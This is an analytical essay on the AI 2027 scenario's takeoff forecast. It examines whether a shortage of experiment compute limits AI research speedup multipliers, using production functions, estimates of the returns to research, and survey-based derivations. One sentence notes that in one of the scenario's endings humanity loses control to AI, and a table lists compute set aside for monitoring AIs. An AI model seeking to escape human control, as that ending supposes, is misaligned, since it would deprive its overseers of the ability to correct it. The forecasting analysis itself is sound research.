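# Compute bottlenecks and the research speedup multipliers in AI 2027

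## The forecast and the objection

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI could advance from coding assistants to superintelligence in under three years. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development, published it on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over more and more of the company's own research. Early in 2027 the AIs do all the coding, and by December they exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and humanity loses control. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and keeps control.

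Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was finishing degrees in computer science at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland recalled that the story's numerical supplements on timelines and takeoff came late and mostly explained the authors' reasoning, since changing the story's pace to fit a new number would have required a lot of rewriting. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the story's events, though their median dates were somewhat later.

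### Four milestones and a multiplier

"Takeoff" is the period between the automation of coding and superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this period starts in March 2027 and estimates how long it would last if the company gained no more training compute. Compute is computing power, meaning chips and the time they run. The median estimate is about one year. All the gain would have to come from software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this restriction because a better algorithm can go into the next AI almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

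The AI 2027 forecast uses four milestones. The last column of the table below gives its median estimate of how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with no AI help and no extra hardware.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
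| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher it has, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same thresholds for the whole research job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is also more capable than any human researcher. On a logarithmic scale, it is twice as far above the company's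 best researcher as that person is above the median one. So if the best researcher's labor is worth four times the median researcher's, this AI's labor is worth sixteen times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and number of copies.

The dispute is over the multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define by comparing two versions of the same company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress and one that may not. If N weeks of work without AI help produce as much algorithmic progress as one week with it, the multiplier is N. Neither version may scale up its compute significantly. An appendix suggests limiting increases in total compute and in the size of the largest training run to perhaps 1% each, and allowing them only for trying out improved algorithms. The company without AI help may still study AIs and train on text that they generate, but it may not use AI to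 choose or run its experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland also fix its human staff at the level that past hiring trends would give, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people.

This definition already includes the time that researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so a shortage of compute lowers the multiplier. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs a workforce in March 2027 equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, but algorithmic progress is only 4 times as fast (5 in the supplement). In September it runs 300,000 copies of an AI that does research better than any human and thinks at about 50 times human speed. The multiplier is then about 50, and the scenario cites the lack of compute for experiments as the reason it is no higher. The forecast therefore accounts for the bottleneck, but critics think it underestimates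 how much the bottleneck would slow progress.

The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human research. Suppose that human research has been halving the cost of training a given class of model every year, and that AI then brings a multiplier of 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days. A multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress only about 5 times in AI 2027's story. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to algorithms and half to growing compute, and compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate.

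Kokotajlo and Lifland in effect divide the human-only time by the multiplier to get calendar time. At a multiplier of 5, three years of human work take 0.6 years. Their simulation raises the multiplier smoothly from one milestone's value to the next, and it gives medians of 0.3 years, 0.3 years and 0.16 years for the three gaps. The human-only medians add up to 118 years, which is a rough total because medians of separate distributions do not strictly add. The multipliers reduce that total to about one year, so the forecast fails if they are much too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% interval for superintelligence is already wide, running from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast rests substantially on intuitive judgment.

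### What an AI company does with its chips

An AI company divides its compute between serving customers and doing research and development. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between the two in 2025, with a larger share going to research in 2024.

Most of the research half does not go into the models that the public sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, unreleased models and the generation of training data. The sample is small, and these are shares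 of spending. Experiments may account for a lower share of the actual computation, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

For *AI 2027* itself, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, sketched how a leading company would shift its compute as AI took over the research:

| Use | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
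| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this breakdown a best guess. His 4% for experiments in 2024 looks low compared with Denain and Wu's estimates, partly because he counts attempts at next-generation models as training, while they count only the final runs of released models. "Experiment compute" has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say how scarce it is.

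Dean expects experiment compute to become a tighter bottleneck as research labor becomes abundant. He keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6%, because a larger share would add more labor but take compute from the experiments that labor needs. His figures also imply that experiment compute grows from roughly 1 million to 5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) within 2027. The takeoff forecast instead holds compute at its level when the superhuman coder arrived.

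Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why experiments need so much compute by describing a typical month at such a company. A big training run takes most of the compute, and a number of teams share the rest. Teams first try an idea in a tiny run, mainly to find bugs. They then test the working version in a small training run, and each team does about one of these per week. The most promising ideas get larger tests, and a few eventually enter the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiment, so few chips sit idle. To test more ideas at the same sizes, the company would need more chips or would have to get more out of each run.

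### The objection

Researchers can't tell by reasoning alone which changes to a training method will work in a large model. They have to train a model to find out, which takes chips and time. If a company gained a million tireless researchers but no new chips, it would do better for a while, because the researchers would write all the code at once, catch bugs before a run begins, and stop a run when its result is clear. Once they had exhausted these improvements, they would still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

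Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this compute objection at length, although its author ends up doubting it. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AIs improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. A defender of the idea might accept that the speedup has some limit but argue that research could still continue at a very high, steady pace. The skeptic in the Forethought note replies that on fixed compute the pace must eventually fall, because the easy improvements are found first and each later one takes more experiments.

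Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments need compute and that this limits progress. They part from their critics over how severe the limit is.

How soon compute limits the speedup depends on what kind of labor the AIs add. On AXRP, Lifland separated coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. With unlimited coding labor and today's taste, a company could implement any experiment instantly, but it would have the same chips and no better idea of which experiment to run. Adding coding labor therefore hits the compute limit fairly soon. Better taste gets more out of the same chips. On Lifland's definition, a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each unit of experiment compute. He too expects the gains from better taste to run out at some point, though much later.

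### Two questions

People disagree about both how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how that speedup changes as the AIs get better and the remaining ideas get harder. The speedup could fade within months even if it starts large, or compound even if it starts modest.

The two are easy to confuse, and *AI 2027* confused them in its timelines model, which predicts when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland explained on AXRP that if AI doubled the speed of research, the model made software progress run twice as fast from then on. But the doubling is only relative to human researchers working on the same problems at the same time. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that speeds up research a million times would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits, though the same AI would transform research today.

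The takeoff forecast avoids this particular error because it compares humans and AIs over the same gap. Its multipliers account for the initial speedup, while the human-only times, which lengthen from 4 years to 19 to 95, reflect the growing difficulty of ideas.

Economists who study the second question summarize it in one number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same idea with a slightly different yardstick, the value of the AIs' research labor. Suppose for the moment that research speeds up in proportion to that labor:

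- With r = 2, the next doubling of the software takes about 1.41 times as much effort as the last one (2 to the power 1/r), while the AIs supply effort twice as fast. It therefore takes 0.71 times as long, and progress accelerates.
- With r = 1, effort and speed both double, and each doubling takes the same time.
- With r = 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long and the explosion fizzles.

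Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers imply an r of about 4. They report that Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model they borrow from, guessed 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. By the same arithmetic, each doubling would take 0.59 times as long as the one before with r = 4, and 0.89 times as long with r = 1.2. Progress would accelerate in both cases, but r should fall as algorithms approach their limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the disagreement to what each side counts as progress. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute newer methods need to match an older AI, while they give more weight to abilities that the older methods might never have reached with any amount of compute.

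All of this supposed that research speeds up in proportion to labor, and the compute objection denies exactly that.

### A formula with a ceiling

To make the objection precise, its proponents borrow a tool from economics. A production function gives the output that results from given amounts of inputs, classically a country's output from its labor and its physical capital. In the application to AI research, L is the cognitive labor that goes into research, K is compute, and Y is the pace of software progress. The usual choice is the function with constant elasticity of substitution:

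Y = [a K^rho + (1 − a) L^rho]^(1/rho)

Setting K and L to 1 for today makes Y equal to 1 as well, so Y = 10 means ten times today's pace. The parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labor. The important parameter is rho, which determines how well one input can replace the other.

Economists often report the same property as the elasticity of substitution, sigma, which is the percentage by which the cheapest mix of the two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. The two parameters are related by rho = (sigma − 1) / sigma, or equivalently sigma = 1 / (1 − rho), so a sigma of 0.7 corresponds to a rho of about −0.43. When sigma is below 1, rho is negative and the inputs are complements, each of little use without the other. When sigma is exactly 1, rho is zero and the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a). When sigma is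 above 1, rho is positive and the inputs are substitutes.

The pace of research has a ceiling only when rho is negative. In that case, the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, because raising L to a negative power is the same as dividing 1 by L to a positive power. Only the compute term remains, so Y approaches a^(1/rho) × K, or a^(1/rho) when K = 1.

Take the case that Forethought works through, a = 0.5 and rho = −0.2. Then 1/rho is −5, and 0.5 to the power −5 is 2 to the power 5, or 32. With today's chips, research could never go more than 32 times as fast as it does now. The table shows the approach to that limit, next to the Cobb-Douglas case with the same a:

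| Research labor (today = 1) | Pace with rho = −0.2 | Pace with rho = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

The two columns hardly differ at ten times today's labor, but they differ by a factor of about 40 at a million times, so a measurement taken early in the automation of research would be of little use for predicting the later stages. A ceiling of 32 would allow *AI 2027*'s multipliers of 5 and 25 but rule out 250 and 2,000. The table doesn't show which values of rho are plausible for AI research, and estimates from other industries vary widely.

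The ceiling also affects the answer to the second question. Near the ceiling, better AIs no longer noticeably speed up research, but each doubling of the software still takes more effort than the last. With r = 2, each doubling would then take 1.41 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.71 times as long without a ceiling.

How the formula treats research taste matters as much as the value of rho. Forethought counts all cognitive labor in L, so the ceiling stays the same however smart the AIs become. If research taste instead multiplies what each chip yields, as Lifland argues, better taste acts like a larger K and raises the ceiling in proportion.

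## The case for a compute limit before AI 2027

In 2023, two years before *AI 2027*, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Epoch AI coded the simulation for him, and readers can adjust and rerun it in Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

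According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has three constant-elasticity production functions, one for ordinary goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labor and effective compute, which counts a chip for more when its software is more efficient. Research improves chips and software, companies train larger models, and the models take over more tasks, including research. The median simulation reached full automation of cognitive work in 2045, 3.6 years after reaching 20%.

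Davidson assumed that research speeds up less than in proportion to labor, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. He raised their number to the power 0.7, so doubling the team makes research 1.6 times as fast. He also assumed that tasks AI could not yet do would slow research. He expected AI research to run about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of it, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. After full automation, he expected superintelligence in under a year, mainly because so much AI labor would be available.

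The model's overview lists compute as a single input, without separating the chips that run AI researchers from the chips that run their experiments. A software improvement may help one more than the other. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an AI, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but a full-size training run to test an idea may need as much compute as before. Compute is also less of a constraint in Davidson's model than in the fixed-compute case in *AI 2027*, because spending on chips rises throughout his takeoff. His fastest scenarios depend largely on companies moving a bigger share of the world's chips into training.

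### Measuring the returns to software research

Whether software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on r, the returns to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure it. They started from a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

Growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up as effort rises, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

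Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the formula to a world in which AIs do all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labor is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). When r is above 1, the formula implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date.

The study covered five kinds of software:

| Field | Progress means less of | Measure of effort | Estimate of r |
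|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish engine) | Computing time for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | Compute to train a model | Authors publishing in the field | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Practice needed to learn a task | Authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
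| SAT solvers (programs that search for values that make a logical formula true) | Computing time | Authors | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization problem) | Computing time | Authors | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Chess is the only case with frequent data. Stockfish's developers publish regular measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests they run, which gave the study 255 data points on efficiency. A cruder method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year), gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

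For each of the other four fields, *Estimating Idea Production* had only one average rate of progress, which it combined with a deliberately vague prior. The SAT solver rate came from another paper's remark that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years. There is therefore very little evidence for the SAT solver r, the highest in the table. The vision and reinforcement learning figures also measure savings in training, whereas the feedback loop needs more AI labor from the same chips.

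The chess estimate is the best of the five, but it measures effort by the number of tests, which are experiments. It shows how progress responds to more experiments and doesn't directly show the effect of adding programmers.

The other four estimates have the opposite problem. Erdil and colleagues warn that a study that counts only researchers may miss the contribution of growing compute for experiments. The study would then attribute to researchers progress that compute helped produce, and its estimate of r would be too high for a company that adds only labor. Epoch AI's summary likewise concluded that a model with labor as its only input overstates the case for a software explosion if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

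### Erdil and Barnett's argument

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett turned this warning into a prediction. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is mostly about where AI will create wealth, but it also argues that automating AI research alone probably would not speed up AI progress dramatically. If researcher effort were the only input, they write, Epoch's earlier estimates would make a software-only explosion about as likely as not. But they think research also needs experimental data and that the two inputs are complements, so the explosion would last only until the AIs ran short of compute and somebody had to build more chips.

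They offer three pieces of evidence. The first is that fast software progress has coincided with fast growth in experiment compute. AI has had the highest rates of both among the kinds of software Epoch has studied, and both rates have recently been about 3 to 4 times a year.

We would expect this whether or not experiments drove progress, because investors who become excited about AI pay for both chips and researchers. Better algorithms also make chips more worth buying, so causation may run from software to compute as well. The inputs are hard to separate even in Epoch's own returns data. The rates in *Estimating Idea Production* imply that the number of authors grew by roughly 90% a year in computer vision and by almost 60% in reinforcement learning, compared with less than 10% for SAT solvers and linear programming. The fields with the fastest software progress also had the fastest growth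 in people, which someone could use to argue that researchers drive all of the progress.

The fact that software and compute grew at the same rate also doesn't mean much. If compute were the only input, the two rates would match only if r happened to be 1. Isolating the effect of compute would require a company or period in which the number of chips multiplied and research staff did not, or the reverse. Erdil and Barnett conclude only that experiment compute is important, and they say the coincidence cannot show how far it complements research effort.

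### Borrowing a number from factories

How long an explosion could last depends on the strength of that complementarity. Erdil and Barnett have no measurement for AI, so they use a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. They write, without showing the calculation, that with the same elasticity in AI research, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

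One can check the claim by putting the constant-elasticity function in place of E in the Jones formula. Suppose the AIs start with as much research labor as today's humans supply, and that this labor then grows in step with software efficiency while compute stays fixed. A 1% increase in labor at first speeds up research by some fraction of 1%, and the fraction shrinks as labor outgrows compute. Progress accelerates only while that fraction, multiplied by λ, is larger than β. With an elasticity of 0.7, software efficiency would improve by the following factors before acceleration stopped:

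| Returns to research (r) | Weight of compute 0.3 | Weight of compute 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | No acceleration | No acceleration |
| 2 | 7 | No acceleration |
| 3 | 36 | 5 |
| 4 | 94 | 13 |

Erdil and Barnett's claim holds for most of the returns Epoch estimated. With equal weights, it holds up to an r of about 3.7. It fails at an r of 4, the value the *AI 2027* forecast implies, and can fail at 3 if compute has a low weight. Even after the fizzle, software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

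The choice of 0.7 matters at least as much. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could transform the economy, cites a survey by Knoblach and colleagues that puts the elasticity for whole economies between 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights on labor and compute, research at fixed compute could never exceed 1.8 times today's pace if the elasticity were 0.45, or about 100 times if it were 0.87. *AI 2027*'s multiplier of 5 would be impossible at the lower value and easy to reach at the higher one. Both values come from respectable estimates, but those estimates are for whole economies rather than AI research.

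Manufacturing supplies a real measurement, and a forecaster who rejects it needs some other reason for choosing a number. But it may not be a fair comparison, because factories adjust to moderate changes in wages and equipment prices. An explosion in AI research would multiply labor thousands of times while the equipment stayed the same, and nobody has observed a factory under those conditions. Researchers can also save compute in ways that factory workers can't save equipment, such as getting more out of old results.

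The comparison could also make an explosion look more likely than it is. Long-run elasticities describe industries that have had years to redesign their production around a new mix of inputs, while the company in *AI 2027* has only months. AIs that think at many times human speed might manage the redesign faster, though. Later in 2025, Davidson disputed the use of such estimates.

### What earlier automation shows

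Erdil and Barnett's remaining evidence is historical. Specialized software libraries now provide a lot of code that researchers used to write themselves, laboratories have bought labor-saving equipment for decades, and AI tools had begun to speed up programming by the time they wrote. None of this caused explosive scientific progress. They take the modest gains as a sign that research tasks are strong complements, meaning that when one task becomes easier, the others still limit the pace of research.

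That is a reasonable reading, though it concerns a different bottleneck. A scientist who no longer writes her own statistical routines still has to choose the question, run the study and interpret the results. Her remaining work limits the gain, and an AI that did the whole job would remove that limit. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the history is not direct evidence about whether such an AI would then run short of compute.

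It is also hard to say how fast research would have gone without the earlier tools. If ideas get harder to find, a steady pace may conceal large gains in productivity. Epoch's returns study had this difficulty with the US economy as a whole. In 66 years of data, it found no statistically significant effect of the number of researchers on productivity growth. Few people would conclude that researchers are useless, and failing to see an effect from software libraries is similarly weak evidence that their effect was small.

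Erdil and Barnett say they know of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research, and that the evidence is too poor to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, at which no ceiling exists. They still call a software-only explosion unlikely by default, because complementarity is common in the parts of the economy for which there is data. The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, published a few weeks later, responds to Epoch's arguments.

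### Greenblatt's weights for labor and chips

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, attempted an estimate for language models themselves in early 2025. He thought the number of people working on their capabilities had roughly tripled each year, but that average quality had fallen, so the quality-adjusted workforce had only doubled. After he applied Davidson's discount for parallel work, research labor grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. He assumed that compute for research had kept pace with compute for training, so hardware grew by a factor of about 4 a year. In his estimate, the growth in labor and hardware together produced algorithmic progress of 3 to 4 times a year.

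To set the weights of compute and labor, he asked how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted to having less. He estimated about 2.5 times slower, based on guesses and some informal polling. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labor 0.6, because 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5.

Labor has the larger weight, yet chips account for about two-thirds of the growth in combined research input, because they multiplied so much faster. This shows how far a labor-only model can go wrong. The following figures take software progress as 3.5 times a year:

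- If labor is the only input, r is about 2.7 and software progress accelerates strongly.
- If both inputs count, r falls to about 1.5, because the total input grew faster than labor did.
- If compute then stops growing, only the labor part of the input can respond to better AI. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.6 gives about 0.9, and progress slows down slightly.

The 0.9 comes from a reader who reworked Greenblatt's first calculation, which contained an error. It is close enough to 1 that small changes matter. Software progress of 4 times a year would raise it to 0.99, and 3 times a year would lower it to 0.79. A larger uncertainty is how much AI labor a better algorithm yields. The calculation assumes that halving the compute needed to train a given model doubles the labor available from fixed chips. But better training methods also make AIs smarter, and Greenblatt later thought that labor might grow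 by closer to the square of that, a factor of four. That would raise 0.9 to 1.8. He put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50%.

Another limitation of Greenblatt's question about a tenth of the compute is that it concerns research with scarce chips and ordinary amounts of labor, while an explosion would have ordinary amounts of chips and an enormous amount of labor. He assumed a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts no ceiling on research speed. The same 2.5-times slowdown is equally consistent with the elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing if compute has a weight of about 0.29 today, and research could then never run more than about 19 times as fast. His estimate is some evidence of how much each input matters now, but it cannot settle whether a ceiling exists.

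### The limits on software in GATE

Epoch released *GATE* in the same month as Erdil and Barnett's argument, but *GATE* limits software gains differently. Its software equation has the Jones form, with total dollars spent on software research in place of effort. The equation has no separate terms for experiment compute and labor, so it cannot model a shortage of either one.

*GATE* slows software progress through diminishing returns to spending. It takes an exponent of 0.4 on research labor from Epoch's Stockfish estimate and multiplies it by 0.35 because labor rises only weakly with spending. The resulting exponent of 0.14 means that doubling the budget makes software progress only about 10% faster. To make progress 5 times as fast, the world would have to spend nearly 100,000 times as much. The exponent stays constant as AI takes over research, although the user can raise it to as much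 as 1.

*GATE* also caps how efficient software can ever become. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the cap that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale:

(log of the maximum − log of current efficiency) / (log of the maximum − log of starting efficiency)

If the maximum efficiency is 10,000 times that of early 2025, progress slows to half its uncapped rate after a 100-fold improvement and to a quarter after a 1,000-fold one. Epoch AI calls the maximum highly speculative. The paper's table of defaults gives 10,000 and its text gives 100,000, with a plausible range from 50 to 100,000,000. One argument for a figure of this size is that algorithms had already improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and another improvement as large seemed more likely than not. A comparison with the human brain would allow a much higher maximum. Epoch advises users of the model to trust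 its qualitative patterns much more than its numbers.

The cap comes from the algorithms, so it would apply even to a company with unlimited chips. A shortage of experiment compute would instead slow research while large improvements remained to be found, and more chips would relieve the shortage.

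## How AI 2027 derived its multipliers (April 2025)

Nobody had measured what happens to AI research when labor increases a thousandfold and the chips stay the same. Erdil and Barnett used a number from manufacturing instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined what a company would do with that much labor, guessed how much each change would help, and compared some of the guesses with small surveys of AI researchers. Of their multipliers, 25 has the most survey evidence and 5 has none. They got 250 and 2,000 by extrapolating from a single survey answer to far beyond the range of human ability.

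### A factor of 5 from coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a company with many superhuman coders, each 30 times as fast as its best human coder, would finish its coding about 100 times faster. Research speeds up far less, because people still have to wait for experiments to run, make sense of the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time and nothing else changed, instant coding would only double the pace.

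Their 5 therefore comes mostly from ways in which cheap coding labor could get more out of the same chips:

| Change | How it works | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The best project can use most of the chips, since it no longer stops for coding | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams find cheaper tests and do more research that needs little compute | 1.2 to 2 |
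| Less waste | AIs catch bugs before a run, watch it live and stop it when the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | One run tests more variables or rules out more confounders | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lost diversity | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritization contributes the most. Suppose the best project normally gets 20% of the compute. If that project got all the compute today, it would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would have little important work to run while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could start the next experiment almost at once, and the project would go about 5 times as fast.

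But the other projects would have to stop in the meantime. The company gains only if the favored project is worth more than the ones it displaces, or if its results help the company choose what to run next. The range of 1.5 to 3 is thus largely a guess about how unequal a company's projects are. The other factors alone multiply to about 2.8.

With it, the total is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The geometric midpoints of the five ranges also multiply to 5.8 (2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89). The interval is fairly narrow because the calculation draws each factor separately, so high and low draws tend to cancel. But someone who underestimates how much research depends on chips will probably set several of these factors too high at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

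AI 2027 settles on a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder after considering some factors the estimate had left out. Such a coder would also help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, which would raise the number. But the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the next milestone, which suggests that it runs high here too. AI 2027 calls the 5 "just a guess", and none of the five ranges comes from data. In a footnote to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland also call its slightly lower figure of 4 an uncertain best guess. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027 and then to 4.

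### The estimate of 417

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments and interprets them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated its multiplier in three ways, and began by extending the list they had made for the coder:

- Flexible prioritization, better debugging with early stopping, and smaller experiments would each add another factor of 1.5 to 3.
- Even fancier experiments would add 1.1 to 1.5.
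- Research taste would improve by a factor of 2 to 8 because the AIs do so much more thinking, and by 1.5 to 5 because the thinking is better.
- Shared blind spots would multiply the result by 0.3 to 1.

The midpoints multiply to about 74. The simulation, which also included the coder's own multiplier, gave 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. AI 2027 set this estimate aside because it "feels too high."

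They don't explain where it goes wrong, but overlap between the factors is a likely cause. Multiplying the factors treats each saving as if the others had not happened. If an AI catches a bug before an experiment starts, stopping the run early can't save the same compute again. And if an experiment has become ten times smaller, moving chips between projects gains less.

The same weakness affects the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which is based on this method alone. For the superhuman researcher, the method gave a figure about 17 times AI 2027's final answer. The overshoot should be smaller for the coder, since its list is shorter and its ranges are lower, but AI 2027 made only a very small correction, from 5.8 to 5.

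### A chain of survey answers

The next estimate starts with a simpler company and changes it one step at a time:

| Step | Effect on research speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times faster on the same chips | 7 | Six poll answers, which the authors then lowered |
| The company has 30 times as many researchers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | A survey of eight people |
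| The researchers are near-copies of each other | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| Total | 26 (8 to 139) | |

A researcher who thinks 30 times faster gets a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. To estimate how much this limits the speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls of researchers about how much faster their work would go with 10 times their current compute, and how much slower with a tenth of it.

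In a Twitter poll, 185 respondents estimated how much faster they would go with more compute. About 26% expected to go less than 20% faster, and 37% expected to more than double their speed. The median estimate was toward the upper end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate of research speed with a tenth of the compute on answers from AI safety researchers in a Slack group. The median of the six answers was 60% of the current speed, with a range from 20% to 100%. One person gave two of the answers, one for theoretical research and one for empirical research. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because safety research usually needs less compute than work on frontier models. The table in their forecast attributes the 40% to a survey, but it is their own adjustment of the median.

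The adjustment is reasonable, since it makes research more dependent on chips, but the result is sensitive to it. The whole chain would give about 52 instead of 26 with the original 60%, and about 10 with the lowest answer, 20%. The 40% matches Greenblatt's equally informal estimate of a 2.5-fold slowdown.

The next step contains an arithmetic error. To get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a power law, in which every tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the speed:

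0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.477 = 0.26

AI 2027 gives the answer as 0.22, but it should be about 0.26. At 0.22, researchers who think 30 times faster make progress 6.6 times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to 7. At 0.26, they would make progress 7.7 times as fast, and the final total would be about 28. The error is harmless and makes the forecast slightly more conservative.

The power law matters more. It is the Cobb-Douglas case with a weight of 0.4 on compute, so it puts no ceiling on research speed. The Slack answers don't fit a power law very well. If a tenth of the compute leaves 60% of the speed, a power law implies that ten times the compute would make research 1.67 times as fast, but the median answer was 1.18. The respondents expected to lose much more from a shortage of chips than to gain from a surplus. If this pattern continues, each further cut in compute would hurt more than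 the last, and research with a thirtieth of the compute would be slower than the power law predicts. But six informal answers can't establish the shape of the curve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about whether to adjust for the fact that AIs don't sleep or take weekends, which in some sense would make them 60 or 100 times faster than people, not 30. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because he did not want to extrapolate further from a poll that asked about having a tenth of the compute.

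No survey supports the factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers. The extra researchers could watch every run, put far more thought into designing and analyzing each experiment, and work on subjects that need few chips, such as theory. The estimate is fairly cautious, because if labor has a weight of 0.6 and Davidson's discount for parallel work applies, 30 times as many researchers make research about 4 times as fast.

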